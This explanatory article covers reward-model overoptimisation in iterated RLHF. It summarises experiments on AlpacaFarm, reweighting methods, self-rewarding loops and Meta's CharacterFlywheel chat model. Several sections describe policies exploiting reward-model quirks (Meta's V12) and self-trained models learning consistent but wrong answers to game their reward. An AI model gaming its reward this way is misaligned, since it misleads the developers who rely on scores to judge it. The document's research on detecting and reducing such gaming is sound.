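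New comparisons should therefore reduce the second kind of error, but not the first. The curve gives a size for the improvement. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a new proxy every time, and suppose that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. The total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

which is b·d·log k more than a single round would give. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, four rounds would put the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high, at 2.96 instead of 0.74, since each round gets a fresh peak of its own. Gao and colleagues didn't expect this to hold for any number of rounds, and they left the assumptions for others to test.

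### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the first systematic study of how overoptimisation changes over several rounds. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions for testing methods like this one cheaply. The policy was a 410-million-parameter model first trained to imitate example answers. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human judge.

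In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the judge picked the better one. The team trained a new proxy on the results and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they checked the policy's proxy and gold scores on 2,000 instructions that neither model had trained on. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds. They used only four seeds for one variant because computing time was limited. Four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, and scoring the resulting policies with the gold model took about 18 more.

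With β = 0.0001, the KL penalty lowered the reward by only 0.02 at a divergence of 200 nats, so it did almost nothing to stop a policy from training past the point where its gold score peaked. Many policies did this in the first round, and beyond about 200 nats the gold score collapsed to below zero.

That figure is not a safety limit for other projects. The longest responses in the experiment had 256 tokens. Over that length, a KL divergence of 200 nats means that the policy gave each token about 2.2 times the probability the original model would have given it (as a geometric average). Best-of-n sampling diverges far less, reaching only 10 nats when it picks the best of 60,000 responses. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

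When the team kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy from the original model each time, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup the team tried.

They also measured the gap in a second way, because averages can miss errors among the highest scores, which matter most in training a policy. They rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance and calculated how much the two distributions differed. In every round, the difference grew again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. A growing difference is a useful warning sign, but matching distributions would be weak evidence that the two models agree, since they can have the same spread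 of scores while ranking the responses in opposite orders.

### Which comparisons to train on

By the fourth round there are four batches of 1,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried training the proxy on the newest batch alone, on all four together, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from the four. To isolate the effect of this choice, they restarted the policy from the original model every round and used only the newest proxy.

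All three strategies prevented the collapse. Training on all the data gave the highest gold scores, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Training on the sample did slightly better than training on only the newest batch. The ranking was already the same in the second round.

The round-one proxy and the newest-batch proxy in round four both learned from 1,000 comparisons, but the later one held up where the first failed, so it matters which policy wrote the responses. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that data from a mixture of sources beat the same amount of data from the starting model. The full collection did better than the equal sample mostly because it had four times as many comparisons.

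The number of comparisons may have mattered more than usual in this experiment. In Gao and colleagues' study, proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 four times didn't help at all, whereas training on four times as many new ones helped a lot. Wolf and colleagues used different models and data, so their threshold may well be different. Still, a proxy with 1,000 comparisons has little data by most standards, and its first few thousand extra comparisons are likely to help it more than the same number would help Meta, which had over a million.

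Keeping every comparison also adds little expense, because all three strategies need the same number of judgements and sampling saves only computing time on a small model. Human labellers cost much more than that computing time, so with them there would be little reason to discard comparisons that were still correct.

### Whether to combine reward models

A developer can combine the reward models instead of pooling the data. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses either the average or the lowest score. Using the lowest means that a response must score well with every model to earn a high reward. Developers hope that the models make different mistakes. Weight averaging takes less compute to run because it merges the models into one by averaging their corresponding parameters.

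Opinions of ensembles were mixed before this study. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* had reported that ensembles helped in a single round, mainly when their scores were combined in more cautious ways, and that plain averaging helped little. In a forum discussion of the 2022 results, under leogao's post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a commenter guessed that ten models with 10 million parameters each would do a lot worse than one with 100 million if the developer simply trained the ten on different splits of the data.

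Wolf and colleagues combined the proxies from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights clearly beat using only the newest proxy, and both did worse than pooling the data. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved more than any other method. By round four, ensembles that used either the average or the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data.

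The ensembles here differ from the usual kind in a way that could explain the weak results. Earlier studies combined models that had learned from the same data. In Wolf and colleagues' version, the oldest member had only ever seen the original model's responses, so it had little basis for judging what the round-four policy wrote, and its opinion counted as much as the newest one's. (That doesn't explain why larger proxies did better, except that a larger model may generalise further from the responses it knows.)

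*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes weight averaging as an established remedy for overoptimisation. Its own method uses information from the policy to make small updates to the reward model during policy training, instead of leaving the reward model unchanged until the next round.

### Where to start the policy

Anthropic started every policy from the same original model. The alternative is to carry on from the last policy, which saves repeating the earlier training. Wolf and colleagues compared the two, along with a compromise that starts between the last round's starting point and its result:

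$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

θ denotes the policy's parameters, and η sets how far to move towards the finished policy. With η = 1, training continues from where it stopped.

Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, and continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. In one comparison, the two policies differed only in their starting point, and both were trained against proxy reward models that had been trained on equal samples from all the rounds. The policy that restarted improved every round. The one that continued overoptimised again in round two and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though its reward model was being trained on new judgements.

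Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy: after so much training, the policy assigns nearly all its probability to a few kinds of response. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. The kettle example showed a milder form of this problem, in which the concentrated policy shifted away from emoji lists slowly. The problem is worse for a real policy because it may never produce the better response during training, and then no reward model can score it.

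On average, the compromise improved steadily each round, but it also failed to recover the seeds that had gone badly wrong. It worked better with the larger proxies, and the team suspects that it might match restarting if given more rounds. The drawback of restarting is that each policy has to learn everything again within 6,000 steps and can't build on good behaviour from earlier rounds.

These results don't quite refute the formula for k rounds. The formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, as the worst performer did. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, but even then it predicts a loss if every round runs far enough past its peak. Wolf and colleagues ran each round for its full 6,000 steps with almost no penalty, and each round started from the policy that the previous one had damaged. The runs with resets by Ackermann and colleagues also continued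 from the current policy, mostly with good results. Continuing from the last policy therefore seems to be a bad idea mainly when nobody has checked whether that policy is still good. A developer who does check could go back to an earlier checkpoint of it instead of the original model.

### Larger studies in 2026

The policy in this experiment is about a thousandth of the size of the largest Llama 3 model, and no larger repeat of the four-round design seems to have appeared by December 2026. Overoptimisation certainly occurs in large systems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a version of a social chat model at Meta that won more than 70% of comparisons under one reward model while users' engagement fell. It's less certain that the strategies would rank the same way in larger models, since doubling the size of the proxies changed the result for ensembles.

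Two 2026 studies each test part of the question. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much a single round can gain from a given number of comparisons. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. They had a fixed model write 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, let the proxy choose among them, and recorded the highest average gold reward achieved at any amount of selection. They didn't train a policy.

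Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K can then gain at most σ√(2K). The comparisons impose a limit of their own. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest, so the best anyone can do is to find the top response among those 2M, and the maximum of n normal draws grows only like √(2 log n). Together,

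$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The experiments agreed. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. (Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell apart at that size, though the larger proxies did favour the square root.) The pattern survived when the judge's choices were random in the Bradley-Terry way, which changed about a third of the labels.

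This could explain why the gains in the four-round experiment flattened. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 raises √(log M) by 0.129. The third thousand adds 0.073 and the fourth 0.050, so even if nothing goes wrong, the last batch adds only about 39% as much as the second. The calculation leaves out the benefit of having newer policies write the responses, because Aouad and colleagues took all their responses from one fixed model. But a plateau after three equal batches is roughly what one would expect from the law, and it need not mean that repeated rounds stop working. To get steady gains from more comparisons, a developer would have to multiply the number of comparisons each round, and Meta's batches for Llama 2 did grow steeply.

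The second study, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), is less encouraging. It argues that retraining can entrench a reward model's errors. The policy's responses determine what the reward model learns from next, but ordinary training ignores this influence and treats the reward model as fixed. If the policy finds poor responses that the reward model overrates, it produces more of them. These responses then fill the next batch of data, and the reward model adapts to that narrow batch.

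The team's small simulations suggest why this makes things worse even though the new labels are correct and should expose the mistake. The failure was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences, and making it larger helped ordinary retraining considerably. Presumably, a model that can't fit everything becomes less accurate in one region when it corrects another. In the main simulation, the reward model also trained on only the last 50 samples, with five new ones at every step, so it no longer had the samples behind anything it had learned more than ten steps earlier. Wolf and colleagues' most successful strategy instead kept all the samples.

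The remedy is to change the score that the policy trains on. In the simplest version, with a true utility U(y) for each response y, the program adds

$$-\gamma\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla r(y)\|^2$$

to the reward r(y). An overrated response loses points and an underrated one gains them, and the correction is largest where another step of training would move the score most. Nobody knows U in practice, so the team also built a version that compares the two latest reward models. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated, and the program lowers the score further.

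They tested both versions on a policy with 1 billion parameters for 500 iterations, using another small language model as the fixed judge. A separate model compared the answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. The version that consulted the judge beat ordinary retraining in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The practical version won 55%, a small effect, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The main results compare trained policies with one another and not with the starting model, so they show that the correction helps, but not that ordinary retraining damaged the language model. The team also trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limits what it can learn and, according to their simulations, makes problems more likely.

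### A judge who never changes

The judge's preferences stay the same throughout all these experiments. A comparison from round one is therefore still correct in round four, and keeping it is unlikely to hurt training. This design favours keeping all the old comparisons, so the results can't show what a developer should do with them when people's preferences have changed.

In the kettle example, suppose a developer has collected four equal batches of judgements, and people turn against emoji lists just before the fourth. The emoji list beats the paragraph 73% of the time in the first three batches and 12% of the time in the last, which comes to 58% in the pooled data. The reward model would still score the emoji list 0.3 higher than the paragraph, even after a full round of new judgements in which people clearly rejected it. A policy that restarts from the original model would then learn to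 write emoji lists again.

A simulated judge also removes the difference between what people choose and what they want, because its score is the definition of quality. Human labellers may pick an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that copied them perfectly would do the same. leogao thinks this difference could plausibly account for most of the difficulty of giving a model the right objective. The judge is also a trained network, and Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. If so, a proxy would look more accurate in the simulation than it would with human labellers.

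If people's preferences change, the finding about starting points probably holds up better than the finding about data, because a policy stuck on a few kinds of response is stuck whether the old reward model was always wrong or has gone out of date. The ranking of the three data strategies, however, could reverse. Training the reward model on only the newest batch did worst on AlpacaFarm, but in the kettle example it would immediately put the emoji list 2 points behind the paragraph, exactly as people now do. Developers don't have to delete old comparisons, though. They could, for example, give them less weight.

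## Correcting the reward model between rounds without new human labels

Developers can weight an old comparison by its age or by how likely the current policy is to write the two responses. They can calculate that likelihood without new human labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used it to refit the reward model on one fixed set of comparisons several times during training.

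### Why more comparisons of the same kind don't help

A reward model that is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly will make some errors even with unlimited data. Suppose that people like answers better as they get longer, up to 200 words, and like them less after that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word. The original model writes 50 to 150 words, so the best fit to comparisons of its answers adds points for each word. Training then produces a policy that writes 300 words or more, and for answers of that length the best fit would subtract points. Fitting the reward model to another million comparisons of short answers would still make it add points for each word.

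The argument holds only if the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly and the policy has changed since the reward model was fitted. If the reward model could represent those preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for every policy, and training on enough data would find them, since even the original policy occasionally writes a long answer. If the policy had not changed, the fitted reward model would still be the best available for the responses the policy writes.

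### Weighting each comparison

The direct remedy is to have people compare the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues instead estimate the fit that such comparisons would have produced. They give each old comparison a weight w, which says how much likelier it would be to turn up if the current policy π had written the responses instead of the original model π₀:

$$w = \frac{P(x)\;\pi(y_{\text{won}}|x)\;\pi(y_{\text{lost}}|x)\;P(y_{\text{won}}\text{ beats }y_{\text{lost}})}{P(x)\;\pi_0(y_{\text{won}}|x)\;\pi_0(y_{\text{lost}}|x)\;P(y_{\text{won}}\text{ beats }y_{\text{lost}})} = \frac{\pi(y_{\text{won}}|x)\;\pi(y_{\text{lost}}|x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{won}}|x)\;\pi_0(y_{\text{lost}}|x)}$$

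P(x) is the chance of drawing the prompt, and the last factor is the chance that people pick the winner. Both cancel, and the program multiplies the usual loss for each comparison by w. With enough data, the reward model approaches the best possible fit for the current policy's responses. The developer has to know the probability the original model gave each response, so the method doesn't work on comparisons of responses from an unknown model.

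The team first tried this on a toy task with a bumpy true reward over a two-dimensional plane and a reward model with only four hidden units, far too few to fit all the bumps. Ordinary PPO soon stopped improving. When the team reweighted after every 200,000 samples, the policy got close to the best possible reward in three stages.

### What the weights cost

Suppose that numbered lists make up 10% of the original model's responses and 90% of the current policy's, and that nothing else has changed. A list is then nine times as likely as before, and any other response is one ninth as likely. Of 1,000 old comparisons:

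| Pair | Comparisons | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists | 10 | 81 | 810 |
| A list and something else | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| No lists | 810 | 0.012 | 10 |

Ten comparisons carry 81% of the weight, and a single wrong label among them affects 8% of the total. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the whole set is worth about 15 equally weighted comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. In general it shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so weights of up to 81 would require roughly 6,600 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. (This is a worst case.)

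Real weights are far more extreme, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each of 106 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the response becomes about 24,000 times as likely. A pair of such responses gets a weight of about 600 million.

The team therefore flattened the weights in its language-model experiments. It replaced π₀'s term in the formula with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new policy, which caps the weight at 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001. No comparison can then have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair of 106-token responses in which every token has become half as likely still has a weight of 0.86. This keeps a few comparisons from dominating, but it also removes most of the correction.

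### Training in stages

In theory, the reward model needs refitting after every update to the policy, which would take far too long. The practical version works in stages:

1. Collect comparisons of the original model's responses once, and fit a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO for 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate the weights for the new policy and refit the reward model on the same comparisons.
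4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate near it, and reset PPO's value model.
5. Go back to step 2.

Longer stages worked better than shorter ones, possibly because a freshly reset value model gives poor estimates at first.

The experiments used Reddit summaries and a shortened version of AlpacaFarm. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the simulated judge and labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses for each policy. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's reference answer.

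| Task and policy | Original model | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
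| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The largest model used GRPO instead of PPO. The first row averages three runs, and every other row comes from one. Three stages beat the better of DPO and PPO by 9 to 11 points on summaries, but only by 2 or 3 on AlpacaFarm. With GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, the smallest model's win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages. With the usual judge, the win rate kept rising to 74.4% in a fourth stage, but only reached 74.9% in a fifth. Three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO on the same number of samples.

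These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but it's less clear that they come from the weights, because the procedure also moves the KL reference at every stage. The team tested this on one run of the smallest model. Ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and moving the reference while keeping the first reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. This fits the large gains from resets in the 2026 experiments that Ackermann also led. The remaining 4 points come from a single run, and the full method's results varied by a couple of points between runs.

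Weights this close to 1 also seem unlikely to have made much difference. If they had helped, raising the exponent should have helped more, at least until noise outweighed the benefit. The team tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 and got win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no trend. It did not try an exponent of zero, which would have isolated the effect of the weights by refitting the reward model with all of them equal. The toy task is therefore better evidence for importance weighting than the language model experiments.

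### The factor that cancels

The chance that people pick the winner cancels out of the weight only if they would judge the pair the same way today. If their preferences have changed, the weight must also be multiplied by the chance of that judgement now divided by its chance when the pair was first judged.

In the kettle example, the emoji list beat the paragraph 73% of the time in January and 12% of the time in June. The January data would produce the June reward model if the weight of each comparison the emoji list won were multiplied by 0.12/0.73, or 0.16, and the weight of each one the paragraph won by 0.88/0.27, or 3.3. But calculating these factors requires the 12% figure, which can only be found by collecting new judgements. Without new judgements, reweighting can at best estimate more accurately what people in January would have thought of the responses that the policy writes in June.

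### Labels from the policy's own agreement

An earlier method, from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024), generates new comparisons instead of reweighting old ones. The trained policy wrote ten responses to each instruction, and the program grouped those that meant the same thing. If one group held at least half of the responses, the program chose that group's highest-scoring member as the winner and a random response from outside the group as the loser. It added these pairs to the human comparisons, refitted the reward model and trained the policy again from the original model.

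With a 7-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, this raised the win rate from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human judges. The made-up labels matched the simulated judge's choice only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In Ackermann and colleagues' reimplementation, the method did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests.

Agreement among the policy's samples shows what the policy usually writes, which may be right more often than not when a question has one answer. The method also tends to discard subjective and creative instructions, where people's tastes matter most, because the ten responses rarely agree.

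Heavier training on self-agreement can fail badly even when answers are objectively right or wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes models trained on mathematics with a reward for matching their own majority answer. Accuracy on unseen problems rose at first, then collapsed while the reward jumped, because the models had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

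### Policies that judge their own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) dropped the separate reward model. They prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to score its own responses, trained it on the resulting preferences with DPO, and repeated this for three rounds. They found that the model got better at both following instructions and judging responses.

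In later work, such gains shrank or reversed within a few rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for four rounds. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. But the policy's worst responses improved along with its best, and the gap between winners and losers shrank ninefold, which left DPO less to learn from. When the original model supplied the losers, the win rate reached 29.1% after four rounds. This remedy relies on the old responses still being worse. If people came to prefer the original model's short answers, training would keep pushing the policy away from them. In *CREAM* (2024), a Llama 3 model trained with plain self-rewarding scored lower on four of five tests after the second round than after the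 first.

A policy that keeps improving may eventually become too good for a fixed judge to assess reliably, so some teams train both. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 compare its own judgements and learn from the ones it preferred. After four rounds, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 39.4%, compared with 35.5% when the model was trained only on its responses. However, the judge also became more lenient. After two rounds, its average score for the same kind of responses had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, and when the model compared two judgements with different scores, it preferred the higher score 98% of the time. In the last two rounds, the team trained the model only on its responses. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

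*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run of gains. One model invents tasks, a second solves them, and a separate reward model judges the solutions. To avoid training the reward model on its own mistakes, J-Zero retrains it on pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. The solver's answer ranks above the task-writer's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single pass.

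With 4-billion-parameter models, results improved through all ten rounds, while two earlier methods peaked in the second. When the judge was frozen, progress stopped after about three rounds, and the final score on open-ended tasks was 16.4 instead of 20.8. The assumption that the assembled answer was better was often wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred that answer only 21% of the time in the first round, and didn't prefer it more than half the time until the fourth. The judge was an existing reward model already trained on preference data, so the loop started with a good deal of information about what people like.

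A frozen judge can support several rounds if it has information that the policy lacks. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the starting model wrote marking criteria from a Wikipedia article that the policy had not seen, and the policy had to find the facts by searching. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on open-ended tasks rose by 6.5, 2.1 and 1.8 points in three rounds.

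According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the most consequential open question in this line of work is whether training a judge on its own output escapes circularity or only moves it elsewhere. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that the early rounds make a model consistent with itself and are not aimed at fitting any outside preference.

Correcting the reward model without new human labels can be enough to repair distribution shift, since the judge only has to apply the same standards to new responses. But these loops don't adjust when people's preferences change. In *J-Zero*, the assembled answer would still rank above the quick one even if people had come to prefer quick answers. Detecting such a change requires new data from people, either fresh comparisons or their behavior when they use the model.

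## Fifteen versions of Meta's social chat model

Meta collected both kinds of data for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can create their own characters, and each character comes with instructions about its personality and tone. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed fifteen versions of the language model behind them, V1 to V15, using a process it calls CharacterFlywheel. It described the process in a report in March 2026. The first seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed at intervals of three to six weeks.

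Meta wanted people to come back to the characters and talk to them at length, a different goal from the one for the assistants in earlier sections. It judged each version by whether people did so.

### How Meta made each version

1. Meta samples conversations from live users and from its own testers, after filters have removed unsafe material and anything that could identify a person.
2. Annotators compare responses, mainly for how engaging they are. In static comparisons they judge responses to a saved conversation. In interactive ones they hold the conversation themselves and choose between two responses at every turn. They also mark responses that break the character's instructions, and rewrite some of them.
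3. The team trains reward models on these choices. A pointwise model scores one response at a time, and a pairwise model looks at two together. Separate user-signal models predict whether a real user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.
4. For rejection sampling, a program picks the most suitable of several language models for each prompt and keeps its best response only if the score clears a threshold. The candidates include models with 405 billion parameters that Meta trains in parallel but doesn't deploy.
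5. The team fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the kept responses, along with safety data, examples that address known failures, and some of Llama 3.1's own fine-tuning data.
6. A short stage of DPO patches urgent problems of safety and style.
7. In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses to saved conversations and the reward model scores them. The team began with an online form of DPO and later switched to GRPO, which did better in a direct test on users.
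8. Before release, the team runs standard benchmarks, has people compare the new version with the old one, calculates how often the reward models prefer the new version, and counts things like lists, emoji and needless refusals.
9. Finally comes a seven-day A/B test, in which a program randomly assigns users to the new version or the current one. Each typically gets 10% of traffic.

Training starts from Llama 3.1 rather than from the previous chat model, so an old version influences the next one mainly through the data, as in Anthropic's weekly cycles. The reference model for the KL penalty is a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints, so it follows the policy slowly. This is a compromise between keeping the reference fixed and resetting it.

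Mixing in Llama 3.1's old data didn't prevent forgetting. V7 scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. On a set of short programming problems, V7 scored 66.6% and Llama 3 scored 86.0%. Meta could accept these lower scores because the model plays characters.

### Engagement breadth and depth

The A/B tests used two measures. **Engagement breadth** is the average share of days on which a user was active. **Engagement depth** is the average amount of activity, in effect the number of messages sent, among users who were active at all:

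$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{active days of user } i}{7}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\text{messages sent by all users}}{\text{number of users who sent any}}$$

Meta reports the percentage difference between the two groups of users. If people on the old version were active two days a week on average, an 8.8% rise in breadth would raise that to about 2.2 days.

Depth can mislead on its own, because a new version changes which users are included in the average. Suppose that 40 of 100 users chat with the old version and send 50 messages each, for a depth of 50. The new version keeps all of them and attracts ten more people, who send ten messages each. Depth falls to 42, although nobody writes less and the total number of messages rises. Similarly, a version that put off casual users would raise depth. Breadth would reveal both changes, so it helps to read the two together.

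### Results after launch

The table gives the change in engagement for each version deployed after launch. The last two columns show how often each of two reward models scored the new version's response higher than its predecessor's. One reward model was trained on testers' conversations (internal traffic) and the other on conversations with real users (user traffic).

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, internal | Reward-model win rate, user |
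|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
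| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

By Meta's count, seven of the eight versions raised engagement breadth (all but V8), and seven raised engagement depth (all but V12). Some of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance. On each measure, the 95% confidence interval lies above zero for five versions, and only V10, V11, V13 and V14 clearly improved on both.

Image generation, rather than better judgements of text, accounts for most of the breadth gains in V9 and V10. V9 let users ask for images, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. V10 began to add images without being asked, and the team calls this the main reason for its 2.1% gain. The results of V11, V13 and V14 are therefore better evidence for the training loop.

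The characters also followed their instructions better over time. In chats where testers mildly provoked them, a language model judge found violations in 26.6% of cases with V2 and 5.8% with V8. On a broader set of conversations, the rate fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all fifteen versions. Meta attributes the improvement to the annotators' marks and rewrites, even though the annotators' main task was to judge engagement.

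### The failure of V12

The reward model trained on user traffic scored V12 above V11 in 70.7% of comparisons, whereas successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. By this measure, V12 looked like the best version yet. The reward model trained on internal traffic scored V12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons, which suggested it was worse than V11. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, with a confidence interval that lies just below zero.

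Meta's explanation is overoptimisation, which researchers had measured in simulations. Reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model's training data barely covered. The two reward models disagreed because V12 had fitted the quirks of one of them.

The team also saw a jump in emoji in V11 and V12, and changed both the annotation guidelines and the training data to bring them down in V13 to V15. Emoji alone can't explain the failure, since V11 had one of the best results of all. (One set of Meta's own figures doesn't show the jump, with emoji in 16.7% of V12's responses compared with 27.8% of V1's.)

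After V12, the team adopted a rule that a new version's win rate under the reward models should stay below 65% and ideally be around 60%. The idea is that real progress between versions is modest, so a very high win rate more likely means that the policy has found a weakness in the reward model. Earlier human comparisons support this. Before launch, people preferred each new version to the last between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while win rates under the reward model were between 53.6% and 57.6%. Noise in human choices could explain that gap. If annotators pick the better response 60% of the time, a version that is better in 57% of pairs will win 51.4% of their comparisons. For V12, the same calculation predicts 54.1%, which is higher than the human win rate of any earlier version.

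The 65% limit works less well as a test, however. On user traffic, V11 reached 66.5% and V14 reached 68.1%, even though Meta says the versions after V12 kept to the rule. V11 and V14 also had the largest breadth gains. If the team had strictly enforced the limit, it would have rejected V14.

The disagreement between the reward models separates the versions better, since V12 is the only one for which they differed by more than 11 points. The internal win rate alone is also informative, as it was lowest for V12, V8 and V15, the three versions without a clear gain in breadth. Eight versions are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that the reward model the policy had fitted less closely gave the more useful warning. Anthropic's split-data test and Meta's second reward model for Llama 2 relied on the same idea.

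### Prompts from the newest version

To isolate the benefit of fresh conversations, the team trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The policy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth.

As at Anthropic, each prompt includes the model's earlier replies, and training changes only the next one. With old prompts, the policy is trained to continue conversations in which an older model wrote those earlier replies. Meta's test measures how much this harms performance in actual use.

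A model can also pick up unwanted habits from the conversation history. The team removed all emoji from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them directly. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta concludes that the policy was copying emoji from earlier turns, and now removes them from the prompts as well. Alternatively, the reward model may have given higher scores to excitable wording, which tends to come with emoji. Repeating the experiment with emoji removed from the prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

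New comparisons worked well for correcting a specific bias in the reward model, which gave higher scores to English replies even when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected extra comparisons and fine-tuning examples, and the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

### How reward models age

Meta's Llama 2 team had warned that a reward model loses accuracy when the policy changes, but gave no figures. The CharacterFlywheel team measured this by training a reward model after each of four batches of comparisons in late 2024, using all the data collected up to that point, and testing every model on every batch. Each cell of the table gives the model's percentage accuracy on static comparisons, then on interactive ones.

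| Reward model trained up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
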